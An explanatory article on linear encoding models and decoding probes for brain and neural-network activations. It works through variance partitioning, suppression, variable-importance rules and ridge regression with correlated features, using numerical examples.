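# Linear encoding models for correlated features, and how they are used to probe neural networks

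## Two ways to relate features to activations

A linear encoding model is a regression that predicts activity from properties of the input that produced it. The activity may come from a brain, such as the signal a scanner records while someone watches a film, or from a layer of an artificial neural network as it processes text, speech or images. Neuroscientists use these models to work out what different parts of the brain represent. People who study artificial networks have mostly predicted properties of the input from the activity instead. Both approaches are complicated by correlations between the properties of natural inputs. Photographs that show a face usually show a body too, so a brain region that responds more strongly to them could be responding to either.

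### Features, activations and the regression between them

A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, takes in text as a sequence of words or pieces of words and passes them through a stack of layers. For each word, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, one per unit and usually several hundred or several thousand in total. These activations depend on the surrounding sentence as well as on the word, so "book" gives different activations in "book that flight" and "hand me that book".

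A feature is a property of the input that a researcher can label or measure without looking inside the network. Two features of a word in a sentence are its identity (which word it is) and its part of speech (noun, verb, adjective and so on). To use word identity in a regression, a researcher turns it into one column for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 where that word occurs and a 0 elsewhere. Part of speech becomes one column for every tag. Each of these groups is a feature space, a set of columns that a researcher adds to a model or removes from it together. In the *Wall Street Journal* text that linguists often use for this purpose, the word identity space has about 51,000 columns and the part-of-speech space has 45.

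The features form a matrix F, with one row per word occurrence and one column per feature. The activations form a matrix A, with the same rows and one column per unit. A linear encoding model approximates A by FW, where W is a matrix of weights. Least-squares regression picks the W that minimizes the sum of the squared entries of A − FW. When no column of F is an exact weighted sum of the others, this W is unique and equals (FᵀF)⁻¹FᵀA. Each unit has its own column of weights, so fitting a layer of 768 units means fitting 768 separate regressions on the same features.

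A single unit and four words are enough to see what comes out. Suppose the unit's activation is 2 for "dog", 4 for "idea", −1 for "sing" and −3 for "fall". With one column for nouns and one for verbs, least squares predicts the average of each group, 3 for the nouns and −2 for the verbs. Each prediction is off by 1, so the squared errors add up to 4. Predicting the overall average of 0.5 for all four words would leave squared errors of 29. The explained variance, R², is one minus the ratio of these two sums:

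R² = 1 − 4/29 ≈ 0.86

If the model has four word columns instead of the two part-of-speech columns, R² rises to exactly 1. This perfect fit is uninformative, because four weights can reproduce any four numbers. Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, a tutorial on encoding models for brain scans, warn that models with more features are more likely to overfit in this way, and that a fair score has to come from data not used for fitting. *Machine Learning for Neuroimaging with Scikit-Learn* (2014) explains R² on such held-out data as the improvement over predicting a constant. It is negative when the fitted model does worse than the constant.

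A decoding probe reverses the direction and predicts a feature from the activations (A to F). Belinkov (2021) describes the usual procedure in *Probing Classifiers*. A researcher runs labelled text through a trained network, records the activations at some layer, and trains a separate classifier to predict the labels from those activations, leaving the network unchanged. The score is typically the classifier's accuracy, which depends on the classifier and the labelled dataset as well as on the network.

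A decoding probe tests whether a feature can be predicted from the activations, whatever else they contain, while an encoding model measures how much of the variation in the activations the feature accounts for. The two results can differ greatly. For example, a layer might have 1,000 units with equal variance, where one unit is high for nouns and low for everything else, and the other 999 have nothing to do with nouns. A decoding probe would identify nouns perfectly, but a noun column in an encoding model would explain only about a thousandth of the layer's variance.

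### Why part of speech is hard to separate from word identity

If a decoding probe recovers part of speech from some layer with 92% accuracy, that is weak evidence that the layer represents grammatical category, because word identity alone predicts part of speech about as well. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) report in *Speech and Language Processing* that in two standard collections of tagged English, 85–86% of distinct words only ever occur with one tag. The rest include some very common words ("back" can take six different tags), so between 55% and 67% of the words in running text can take more than one tag. But most of these have one tag much more often than any other. Giving each word the tag it had most often in the training data is therefore right about 92% of the time, while the best automatic taggers, and people, reach about 97%.

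So a probe could reach about 92% on a layer that carried only the identity of the current word. Only the last five points or so require information about context. Word identity is a confound here, a property correlated with the feature of interest that could produce the same result on its own.

Zhang and Bowman (2018) encountered this problem in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They trained decoding probes on LSTMs, a type of network then standard for text, including an untrained one with random weights. When the probes were trained on all of the roughly 50,000 labelled sentences, the untrained network came within 3 percentage points of the best language model on part of speech, and within 8 on a harder task with 1,327 grammatical tags. A random network has learned no grammar, but it mixes its input words in a way that leaves them recognisable. Zhang and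 Bowman suspected that their probes were memorising combinations of words and their tags.

Two further results support them. When they cut the probe's training data to 1%, which left it much less to memorise from, the untrained network's score fell below that of the most-frequent-tag rule, while the best language model's part-of-speech score fell by only 2 points. When they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word instead of a tag, the untrained network scored higher than every trained one. Training a language model evidently adds grammatical information to its activations, but the probe's accuracy with the full training data is a poor measure of how much.

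Switching to an encoding model does not remove the confound. Nouns and verbs are different words, so a model with only part-of-speech features will also explain variance that comes from word identity. Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the same problem in brain activity recorded during short film clips. They fitted a model using only labels for the objects and actions on screen. It predicted activity in areas known to respond to object categories, but also in early visual areas and areas sensitive to motion. They attributed the predictions in these visual and motion areas to the correlation between a scene's content and its low-level visual properties.

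An encoding model can include both feature spaces at once. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) argue for encoding models of network activations largely for this reason, using word identity and grammatical category as their example. The features are still correlated in the joint model, though, and the correlation can be severe. If every word had exactly one part of speech, the noun column of F would equal the sum of the columns for all the nouns. Part of speech would then add no information beyond word identity, and W would not be unique. Only words that occur as more than one part of speech in the training data prevent this redundancy.

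### From brain imaging to neural networks

Encoding models came into brain imaging in the 2000s, and *Encoding and decoding in fMRI* (Naselaris, Kay and colleagues, 2011) is the standard account of them. Its main example is a 2008 study in which people looked at grey-scale photographs in a scanner. The researchers described each photograph by the outputs of a large bank of Gabor wavelets, filters that pick out edges of a particular position, orientation and fineness. They then used linear regression to predict the activity of each voxel (a small cube of brain tissue, the unit of measurement in a scan) from these outputs, and tested the predictions on photographs that had not been used to fit the model. The nonlinear step from pixels to features was fixed in advance, and only the linear step from features to activity was fitted. The choice of features is therefore the hypothesis, which researchers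 test by measuring how well the model predicts activity for new photographs.

According to Naselaris and colleagues, the great advantage of encoding models is that they are easy to compare. Two encoding models predict the same activity, so their scores are in the same units. A decoder for scene categories is scored by the percentage of correct answers and a decoder for wavelet outputs by something like a correlation, and there is no obvious way to compare the two. In one reanalysis of the photograph data, a wavelet model predicted some voxels well in early visual areas, and a model built on scene categories predicted some well at higher stages. Naselaris and colleagues add that an encoding model can in principle be finished, because once it explains all the variance that isn't noise, no other feature is needed. Decoding has no such stopping point, since however well one feature can be decoded,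 some untested one might be decodable too.

For artificial networks, decoding probes came first. Belinkov traces them to 2015 work on word embeddings (a fixed list of numbers for each word), followed in 2016 by several studies of translation networks and sentence representations. Also in 2016, Alain and Bengio attached linear classifiers to successive layers of image-recognition networks (*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*). They compared the probes to thermometers because they can be placed at many points without disturbing what they measure. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probes' error on held-out images fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers, with almost no increases along the way.

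This result is puzzling because the network computes each later layer from an earlier one, so the later layer cannot contain more information about the input. (Formally, this is the data processing inequality: if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z has at most as much information about X as Y does.) Alain and Bengio conclude that the information becomes easier to use with depth. The pixels already contain the information that distinguishes the classes, but not in a form a linear classifier can use well, and the network gradually makes the classes easier to separate linearly.

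So a sufficiently powerful probe would find the classes at every layer, including the input. Neuroscientists call this "decoding from the retina". Naselaris and colleagues imagine a nonlinear classifier that tells faces from houses using recordings from the retina. It could well succeed, since the retina passes on all the visual information the brain will later use, but the retina doesn't recognise faces. The classifier would have done in one step what the visual system does over many. A probe's power in this sense is called its expressivity, the range of mappings it can learn. A highly expressive probe can work out the classes itself, even where the network hasn't. It can also memorise, and such probes have learned to reproduce labels that researchers assigned to words at random.

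Many researchers therefore keep to linear probes. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, give the usual justification, which is that a single downstream neuron could read out linearly decodable information directly, making that information "explicit" in the code. They also point out that a linear decoder can still overfit. It has one weight per measured channel, and with many channels it can learn to separate particular pictures of cats from particular pictures of dogs even in the retina. Only a test on different cats and dogs can show whether it separates the categories. The equivalent for part of speech would be to test the probe on words absent from its training data, where memorising the tag of each training word doesn't help.

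Some researchers reject the restriction. According to Belinkov, they hold that the most complex probe available gives the best estimate of how much information a layer has about a property. That is correct for estimating information, but by this measure the retina has at least as much information as any later stage of visual processing.

### Matching the probe to the purpose

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, tried to settle such disputes by arguing that a probe's direction and expressivity, the two main choices, should depend on the research goal. They work through five such goals.

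Sometimes the goal is only to find out whether a feature can be predicted from the activations, as when doctors want to detect a disorder from a brain scan. A decoder of any complexity can be used for this. The result gives little information about how the system works, and none about whether it uses the feature.

A more demanding goal is to establish whether later stages of the system could use the feature. This also requires a decoder, but one that can compute roughly what the next stage can. Researchers usually choose a linear decoder, and Ivanova and colleagues think this choice needs more justification than it usually gets. Most of the steps between layers in a language network are nonlinear, so a linear probe may miss information that the next layer can easily extract. They suggest measuring how complex a mapping must be to recover the feature, which gives a degree of difficulty instead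 of a yes-or-no answer.

Researchers who want to know how a network organises a feature are testing a hypothesis about the form of the mapping between the feature and the activations. They can test it by predicting activations from features or features from activations. A simple mapping is the more interesting finding, because a highly nonlinear network need not arrange its classes so that a flat boundary separates them. Alain and Bengio's result is an example of this kind of finding.

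Encoding models and decoders can also guide experiments on the network. An encoding model can identify single units that respond strongly to a feature, and a decoder can find a pattern spread across a whole layer. The researcher then deletes or alters what the probe found and checks whether the network's behaviour changes. Ivanova and colleagues see no theoretical reason to prefer simple probes for this, but they caution that the effects of such damage are hard to interpret. For example, removing part-of-speech information from an early layer will hurt performance even if the network only processes it several layers later.

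For the remaining goal, comparing feature sets, they recommend an encoding model, for much the same reasons as Naselaris and colleagues. They reason that if phonetic features predict a layer's activations better than syntactic ones do, then phonetic features are what mainly drives that layer. They add a condition about size, because a feature set that listed every letter of every word would almost certainly predict activations better than a set of syntactic labels, but would teach us very little about the network. Comparing word identity with part of speech is nearly that case, since word identity has 51,000 columns and part of speech has 45.

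Correlation between feature sets is a further obstacle, even when the sets are the same size. The inference about phonetics and syntax rests on two separate models, each with one feature set. If the sets are correlated, each model's score includes some variance due to the other set, which may account for much of the better score. In decoding, conditional probing partly addresses this problem by measuring how much the activations improve the prediction of part of speech when the word is already known. For encoding models, the solution is to put both feature spaces into one regression and measure what each contributes.

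## How regression divides explained variance among correlated features

In a hypothetical network that processes speech, one unit's activation across many recordings has a correlation of 0.6 with the pitch of the voice and 0.5 with the speaker's sex (coded 1 for women and 0 for men). The two features also have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, because women's voices are mostly higher than men's. This situation is common. Does the unit respond to pitch, to sex or to both?

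### Unique and shared variance

With a single feature, R² is the squared correlation, so pitch (feature 1) explains 0.36 of the unit's variance and sex (feature 2) explains 0.25. Together they explain much less than the sum of 0.61. The R² of a joint model with two features depends only on the three correlations, by a standard formula that O'Brien (2018) gives in *A consistent and general modified Venn diagram approach*:

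R²(1,2) = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of the activation with each feature, and r₁₂ is the correlation between the features. For the speech unit, this gives (0.36 + 0.25 − 0.48) / 0.36 ≈ 0.361. The formula is exact for the data used to fit the model. Held-out data bring complications, discussed below.

The joint model contains each of the single-feature models, so subtracting one of their scores from the joint score shows how much R² drops when the other feature is removed. That drop is the feature's unique variance:

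unique(1) = R²(1,2) − R²(2) = 0.361 − 0.250 = 0.111

unique(2) = R²(1,2) − R²(1) = 0.361 − 0.360 = 0.001

The remainder is the shared variance, which either feature could explain without the other:

shared = R²(1) + R²(2) − R²(1,2) = 0.360 + 0.250 − 0.361 = 0.249

Statisticians have used this method since the 1960s as commonality analysis, and neuroscientists mostly call it variance partitioning. It requires only the models' scores, so each "feature" can be a feature space with thousands of columns.

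Part of speech and word identity are an extreme case of correlated features, because word identity determines part of speech if every word has only one. In the four-word example with "dog", "idea", "sing" and "fall", part of speech explained 0.86 of the unit's variance and word identity explained all of it. The joint model also explains all of it, so part of speech has a unique variance of 0, word identity has 0.14 and they share 0.86. Part of speech would have a unique variance of 0 for any other unit too, even one that only separates nouns from verbs.

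With three feature spaces there are seven models to fit: three with one space, three with two and one with all of them. Nalborczyk, in *Making sense of commonality analysis*, works through a simulated example. Its three features explain 0.3600, 0.1600 and 0.2500 of the variance alone. In pairs they explain 0.4132 (features 1 and 2), 0.5104 (1 and 3) and 0.3077 (2 and 3), and all three together explain 0.5239. These seven scores give seven parts:

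| Part | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to 1 | R²(1,2,3) − R²(2,3) | 0.2162 |
| Unique to 2 | R²(1,2,3) − R²(1,3) | 0.0135 |
| Unique to 3 | R²(1,2,3) − R²(1,2) | 0.1107 |
| Shared by 1 and 2 only | R²(1,3) + R²(2,3) − R²(3) − R²(1,2,3) | 0.0442 |
| Shared by 1 and 3 only | R²(1,2) + R²(2,3) − R²(2) − R²(1,2,3) | 0.0370 |
| Shared by 2 and 3 only | R²(1,2) + R²(1,3) − R²(1) − R²(1,2,3) | 0.0397 |
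| Shared by all three | R²(1) + R²(2) + R²(3) − R²(1,2) − R²(1,3) − R²(2,3) + R²(1,2,3) | 0.0626 |

Feature 2 explains 0.16 of the variance alone but only 0.0135 uniquely. The table shows that the rest is shared with the other two features. About equal parts are shared with each one separately, and a larger part is common to all three.

Variance partitioning with m feature spaces requires fitting 2ᵐ − 1 models and divides the explained variance into as many parts. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* (Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues, 2022) describes the method as practical for only two or three spaces. One of the paper's analyses uses 22 spaces, for which variance partitioning would require more than four million models.

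### Where a feature's weight comes from

The joint regression also gives each feature a weight. If the activation and both features are standardized (mean 0, variance 1), the weights for the speech unit are 0.556 for pitch and 0.056 for sex. Sex has about a tenth of the weight of pitch, although its correlation with the activation is nearly as high.

The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem explains why. It states that a feature's weight in a joint least-squares model depends only on the part of that feature that the other features cannot predict. The calculation for the sex feature has three steps.

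1. Predict sex from pitch. The best linear prediction is 0.8 × pitch. Subtracting it leaves a residual, e = sex − 0.8 × pitch, which has a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.
2. Find the covariance of this residual with the activation, which is 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.02.
3. Divide the covariance by the variance of the residual. The weight is 0.02 / 0.36 = 0.056.

The residual is large for women with low voices and men with high voices. These speakers determine the weight for sex, because everyone else's sex is roughly what we would predict from their pitch.

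This works because any weighted sum w₁ × pitch + w₂ × sex can be rewritten as (w₁ + 0.8w₂) × pitch + w₂ × e, where e is the residual sex − 0.8 × pitch. Since e is uncorrelated with pitch, its best weight, w₂, is the same whether or not pitch is in the model. The squared correlation of e with the activation is the unique variance of sex, 0.02² / 0.36 ≈ 0.001.

The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves the theorem for groups of columns, which covers feature spaces. It also warns against removing the influence of pitch from the activation alone. Removing it from the activation as well as from sex leaves the weight unchanged, but in the example, regressing what is left of the activation on sex itself would give a weight of 0.02, about a third of the correct value.

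People often describe such a weight as the effect of sex "holding pitch constant". The textbook warns against taking this literally, because the theorem is purely algebraic and nobody has held pitch constant. The weight describes how the unit's activation varies with sex in recordings where sex and pitch depart from their usual relationship.

### How correlation makes the weights less certain

Because only 36% of the variance of sex is independent of pitch, the data contain less information about its weight than they would if the features were uncorrelated. *Two seemingly paradoxical results in linear models* (2019) derives the size of this loss from the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. For a fixed amount of noise, the variance of an estimated weight is inversely proportional to the variance of the feature's residual. Correlation therefore multiplies it by the variance inflation factor (VIF):

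VIF = 1 / (1 − R² of the feature predicted from the other features)

For the speech unit, the variance inflation factor is 1 / 0.36 = 2.78 for both features, so a researcher would need 2.78 times as many recordings to estimate the weights as precisely as with uncorrelated features.

With 100 independent recordings, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.21 to 0.32 for the weight of sex and 0.29 to 0.82 for the weight of pitch. We could then conclude that the weight of pitch is positive, but the weight of sex could be positive or negative. With 1,000 recordings, the interval for sex narrows to between −0.03 and 0.14, which still includes zero. With around 2,200, the interval would typically exclude zero, and the unique contribution of sex, a thousandth of the unit's variance, would be statistically significant.

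O'Brien notes that the VIF drops out of the significance test for a weight, which compares the feature's unique variance with the variance that the model leaves unexplained. Correlation still affects the test because it reduces the unique variance, which for a given weight is the squared weight divided by the VIF.

### What a unique variance near zero means

For the speech unit, sex adds almost nothing to a linear prediction of activation once pitch is in the model. The unit's activation is still related to sex, however. Sex alone explains a quarter of the variance, so a decoding probe could use this unit to guess the speaker's sex better than chance.

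Sex may still influence the activation indirectly, since a speaker's sex affects the pitch of the voice, and pitch may in turn drive the unit. If this were the only connection, the correlation between sex and the activation would be 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, close to the 0.5 in the example. The joint model would then credit all of sex's influence to pitch.

The unit might also respond to neither feature directly. Suppose it tracks a third property of the voice that correlates 0.98 with pitch and 0.82 with sex. If the activation had a correlation of 0.61 with this property and no other connection to the two features, all three correlations in the example would be the same. Pitch would get most of the credit only because it correlates more strongly with the third property than sex does. The partition cannot distinguish this case from one in which the unit responds to pitch itself.

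The shared 0.249 is more than two thirds of the variance the joint model explains, and the regression gives no basis for assigning it to either feature. Reporting only the unique parts would suggest that these features have little to do with the unit.

### Suppression and negative shared variance

Papers often illustrate variance partitioning with a Venn diagram, in which each circle represents the variance one feature explains and the overlap represents the variance they share. Xiang, Mur and Diedrichsen (2025), in *Variance explained by different model components*, argue that the diagram misrepresents how regression behaves. The diagram comes from the analysis of variance that Ronald Fisher developed for experiments with uncorrelated factors, where the separate contributions add up. With correlated features, the joint model can explain less variance than the separate models do in total,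 the same amount, or more.

In their simplest counterexample, one feature explains half the variance and another explains none, but together they explain all of it. This can happen, for example, when a unit's activation equals the power of a speaker's voice. Feature 1 is the total power of the recording, voice plus background noise, and feature 2 is the power of the noise. If voice and noise power are independent and have equal variance, feature 1 explains half of the activation's variance. Feature 2 explains none, because the noise is unrelated to the voice. But total power minus noise power equals voice power, so the joint model has an R² of 1.

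In this case, called suppression, the shared variance is 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5, which a diagram cannot show as an area. The unique parts are 1 for total power and 0.5 for noise, which add up to more than the total variance. The noise feature has a large unique variance, even though the unit does not respond to noise, because it corrects an error in the total power feature. The size of a feature's unique variance therefore does not prove whether a unit responds to that feature.

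Suppression also affects the weights. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* (Nickerson and Brown, 2019) compares four cases in which feature 1 has a correlation of 0.44 with the outcome and 0.60 with feature 2. Only feature 2's correlation with the outcome changes. The table gives the weights from the paper and the joint R² and shared variance that follow from the correlations.

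| Correlation of feature 2 with outcome | Their name for the case | Weight of feature 1 | Weight of feature 2 | Joint R² | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | Redundancy | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.200 | 0.102 |
| 0.10 | Negative suppression | 0.59 | −0.26 | 0.236 | −0.032 |
| 0.00 | Classical suppression | 0.69 | −0.41 | 0.303 | −0.109 |
| −0.20 | Reciprocal suppression | 0.88 | −0.73 | 0.530 | −0.296 |

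In the second row, feature 2 has a positive correlation with the outcome but a negative weight. When all the correlations are positive, the feature with the weaker correlation with the outcome gets a negative weight if the correlation between the features is greater than the ratio of the weaker outcome correlation to the stronger one. For the speech unit, this ratio is 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83, just above the 0.8 correlation between pitch and sex. If that correlation were 0.9 and nothing else changed, the weight for sex would be −0.21. A researcher who judged the unit's response to sex by this weight would conclude that it activates more for men's voices, although it activates more for women's.

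Nickerson and Brown count any such reversal as suppression, a wider definition than the one based on R². At a correlation of 0.9, the shared variance of pitch and sex would still be 0.24, so a weight can have an unexpected sign even when the shared variance is positive.

The VIF does not reveal this either. It depends only on the correlation between the features, so it is 1.56 in every row of the table. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026), a study of how language models store phrases such as "pick up", makes this point about its own regressions. In one condition, the weight for frequency was probably negative when predictability was left out, with 95.8% of the posterior probability below zero. When predictability was included, the weight leaned positive and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The study infers suppression only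 in that condition, because adding predictability did not change the weights this way anywhere else.

How often suppression occurs in practice is less clear. Xiang and colleagues calculate that it occurs in half of all possible combinations of the three correlations. But researchers usually choose features they expect to predict the activity, not random ones, and Nickerson and Brown describe redundancy as the most common situation. Averaging over the units in a network layer can also hide suppression. If one unit has a shared variance of 0.25 and another has −0.25, the average is zero, as it would be if the features had no shared variance in either unit.

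### Contributions that add up by coincidence

A shared variance of zero can mislead even for a single unit. It is natural to read it as a sign that the features are uncorrelated, but Xiang and colleagues show that it also occurs whenever

r₁₂ = 2r₁r₂ / (r₁² + r₂²)

In one example, two features with a correlation of 0.82 explain 39% and 11% of the variance separately and exactly 50% together. The separate figures add up to the joint figure because the overlap and suppression between the features happen to cancel out.

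### When adding a feature lowers the score

Adding a feature can never lower R² on the data used for fitting, because least squares could always give it a weight of zero. A feature's unique variance therefore cannot be negative on that data. It can be negative on held-out data if the larger model overfits, and Xiang and colleagues point out that a Venn diagram cannot show negative unique variance.

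*The Promises and Pitfalls of Variance Partitioning*, by Tarhan, describes a case from brain scans of people watching videos of everyday actions. One feature space recorded how much each of 20 body parts was involved in the action, and the other recorded which body parts were visible. In several brain regions, the first feature space had negative unique variance. The average variance inflation factor (VIF) was 129, and less than 1% of the variance of a feature with that VIF is independent of the other features. The negative values disappeared when Tarhan scored the models on the data used to fit them. They also disappeared with penalised regression, which limits overfitting by keeping the weights small.

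Overfitting distorts the partition even when no part becomes negative. Suppose the joint model's held-out R² is 0.05 lower than it would be with unlimited data, while the smaller models are unaffected. Each unique part is then 0.05 too low and the shared part 0.05 too high. This makes the features look more redundant than they are, which an analyst could easily mistake for a finding about the network.

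Some researchers replace negative scores with zero. In *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2025) do this for models of brain activity, on the grounds that negative variance has no interpretation. This tends to make averages over many recording sites too high, because noise can still push a score above zero but not below it.

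### Regression as a projection

Xiang and colleagues suggest a geometric picture as an alternative to the Venn diagram. Each variable is an arrow of length 1 in a space with one dimension per recording. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is their correlation, so pitch and sex are 37° apart. All weighted sums of the two features lie in one plane. The joint model's prediction is the point in this plane closest to the tip of the activation arrow, which is the arrow's perpendicular projection onto the plane. The squared length of this projection is the joint R². The squared length of the activation arrow's projection onto a single feature's line is the R² of that feature alone.

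For the speech unit, the projection has a length of 0.60 and lies between the two features, 3° from pitch and 34° from sex. Because it is so close to pitch, adding sex to a model that already includes pitch barely changes the prediction. If the projection fell outside the angle between the two features, at least one weight would be negative.

Adding up the squared lengths of the two separate projections gives a compact formula for the shared variance:

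shared = R²(1,2) × r₁₂ × cos(2ψ)

Here ψ is the angle between the shadow and the line halfway between the two features. For the speech unit, ψ is about 15° and the shared variance is 0.361 × 0.8 × 0.861 ≈ 0.249, as before. When the features are positively correlated, the shared variance is positive if the shadow is within 45° of the halfway line, zero at 45° and negative beyond that. The positive and negative ranges cover equal parts of the plane, which explains the figure of one half for suppression.

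So the shared variance depends on the activation's direction as well as on the features, and the same two features can be redundant for one unit and suppress each other for another. Xiang and colleagues conclude that explained variance always depends on which other features are in the model, so it is not a fixed property of the data that can be divided into pieces.

O'Brien's more modest remedy is to draw at most two circles at a time. One represents the variable to be explained and the other represents all the features used to explain it, so the overlap always equals R². This avoids impossible areas, but the diagram no longer shows the features separately, which was the purpose of the original.

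In a poster with the same title, Xiang and colleagues used simulated brain data to test several ways of deciding whether a component is present. "Knock-in" measures what a component adds, while "knock-out" measures what the full model loses without it, as unique variance does. When the data contained only one component, knock-in also detected others that were not there. Knock-out missed the interaction of two components when the data contained only that interaction, because the other components could account for most of it. Xiang and colleagues got more reliable results by comparing a whole family of models and either choosing the best one for the group of subjects or taking a Bayesian average.

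### Rules for dividing the shared part

Some researchers want a single number for each feature, with the numbers adding up to the joint R². This requires a rule for dividing the shared variance.

The best-known rule averages over orders of entry. If pitch enters the model first, it gets 0.360 and sex adds 0.001. If sex enters first, it gets 0.250 and pitch adds 0.111. The averages are 0.236 for pitch and 0.126 for sex, which add up to 0.361. With two features, this amounts to giving each its unique variance plus half of the shared variance. Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, trace the method to a 1980 book by Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, whose initials give it the name LMG. Statisticians in different fields later rediscovered it several times, and in 1992 one of them recognised it as the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing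 the proceeds of cooperation fairly among the players. For p features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ R²(S ∪ {i}) − R²(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features and |S| is the size of the set. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the shares cannot be negative as long as adding a feature never lowers the fit. Held-out R² does not meet this condition.

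One objection to LMG is that it credits features the model hardly uses. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) gives the example y = x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃, where all three inputs have the same variance, x₁ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.9, and x₂ is independent of both. The third input contributes almost nothing to y, but its LMG share is about 20%. Proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD) is an alternative developed in response to this problem.

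Whether the 20% is a mistake depends on what the share is meant to measure. *The Importance of Variable Importance* (2022) defends LMG as compatible with any causal structure among the features, even when some have a weight of zero. If x₃ causes x₁, as sex affects pitch, then x₃ matters for y, and a rule based only on its weight would miss this. PMVD comes closer to measuring what a feature contributes given the others.

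*Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) makes the more basic criticism that LMG judges a feature partly by models that leave out other important features, and that it is unclear why such models should count. For example, when several features are exact copies, LMG gives each an equal share, so adding copies shrinks the share of the original. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* argues that it should instead be impossible to estimate the importance of one copy, and that a valid confidence interval for it would be infinitely wide. A follow-up, *Feature Importance* (2023), concludes that leaving out one feature at a time, as unique variance does, is much simpler and takes much less computation than Shapley values, which offer little beyond it.

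The product measure is much cheaper to compute because it needs only the joint model. It multiplies each feature's weight by its correlation with the activation, which gives 0.556 × 0.6 = 0.333 for pitch and 0.056 × 0.5 = 0.028 for sex. These also add up to 0.361. Dupré la Tour and colleagues adapted the measure to feature spaces and held-out data. If â is the joint model's prediction of a unit's activation a, measured from its mean, and âⱼ is the part of the prediction that comes from feature space j, the share of that space is

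R²ⱼ = Σ âⱼ(2a − â) / Σ a²

where the sums run over the held-out inputs. The shares always add up to the joint R², and the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of spaces. Their drawback is that they can be negative even on the data used for fitting. In an example from the same paper, one feature gets a share of −1 and the other gets 2. Small negative shares might be ignored, but for large ones Dupré la Tour and colleagues suggest removing or merging feature spaces.

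The rules differ most under suppression, as the example with voice power and background noise shows:

| Measure | Pitch, sex | Total power, noise | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² alone | 0.360, 0.250 | 0.50, 0 | How well does the feature predict the activation without the other? |
| Unique variance | 0.111, 0.001 | 1, 0.50 | How much worse would the joint model be without it? |
| LMG (Shapley) | 0.236, 0.126 | 0.75, 0.25 | How much does it add on average, over all orders of entry? |
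| Product measure | 0.333, 0.028 | 1, 0 | How much of the joint model's R² comes through its weight? |

The noise feature gets 0, 0.25 or 0.50 depending on the measure, even though the unit's behaviour is completely known. More data would not settle which number is right, because the measures quantify different things.

Unique variance is the appropriate measure for testing whether a unit distinguishes parts of speech beyond what word identity can explain. In the four-word example, the unique variance of part of speech is zero. LMG would assign it 0.43, half of the 0.86 that the two feature spaces share, but this value results from LMG's rule of dividing shared variance equally and is not evidence that the unit represents grammar. The product measure has no definite value in this example because many sets of weights fit equally well and divide the explained variance differently. Selecting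 one set requires an additional criterion, such as a penalty on large weights.

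## Fitting many correlated features at once

Encoding models often have more features than data points. *Fit a voxelwise encoding model with both WordNet and motion-energy features*, a tutorial from Berkeley's Gallant Lab, predicts brain activity during film clips from 6,555 features that describe motion on the screen and 1,705 labels for objects and actions. Blood flow lags a few seconds behind neural activity, so the tutorial uses four delayed copies of each feature, which makes 33,040 columns for only 3,600 time points. Infinitely many sets of weights then fit the data equally well, and most of them predict new data badly.

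### How ridge regression treats near-duplicates

Least squares is also unreliable with only two features if they are nearly identical. Suppose two programs estimate the pitch of each recording, and their estimates have a correlation of 0.99. A unit's activation has a correlation of 0.60 with the first estimate and 0.58 with the second. Least squares gives them weights of 1.30 and −0.70. A little noise could swap the two correlations with the activation, which would also swap the weights.

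The cause is the inverse of FᵀF in the least-squares formula. Inverting this matrix means dividing by its eigenvalues, which measure how much the data vary along certain combinations of the features. With two standardized features, these combinations are their sum and their difference, and the eigenvalues per recording are 1.99 and 0.01 respectively. The data therefore determine the sum of the two weights well, but dividing by 0.01 magnifies any noise in their difference a hundredfold.

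Ridge regression avoids this by adding a penalty on large weights. It minimizes

‖a − Fw‖² + λ‖w‖²

where a is the unit's activation across all inputs, w is its column of weights, ‖ ‖² stands for a sum of squares, and the positive number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

w = (FᵀF + λI)⁻¹Fᵀa

where I is the identity matrix. The formula adds λ to every eigenvalue before the inversion, so there is a unique solution even when some eigenvalues are zero. For the two pitch estimates, a λ of 0.1 per recording raises the small eigenvalue from 0.01 to 0.11 and hardly changes the large one.

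| λ per recording | Weight of first estimate | Weight of second estimate | R² on the data used for fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (least squares) | 1.30 | −0.70 | 0.370 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.353 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.311 |

Ridge divides the effect between the two features because it penalizes squared weights. A single weight of 0.6 has a penalty of 0.36, but two weights of 0.3 make almost the same prediction with a total penalty of only 0.18. The lasso, a related method, penalizes absolute values instead, so the penalty is 0.6 in both cases. *Regularized Machine Learning for System Identification of Ship Free-Running Manoeuvres* (2026) notes that the lasso may therefore keep one of several correlated features arbitrarily.

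A ridge weight thus depends on the penalty and on how many near-copies of the feature are in the model. A feature with a small weight may be unimportant, or it may share its effect with correlated features. This is one reason Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn against reading fitted weights as contributions.

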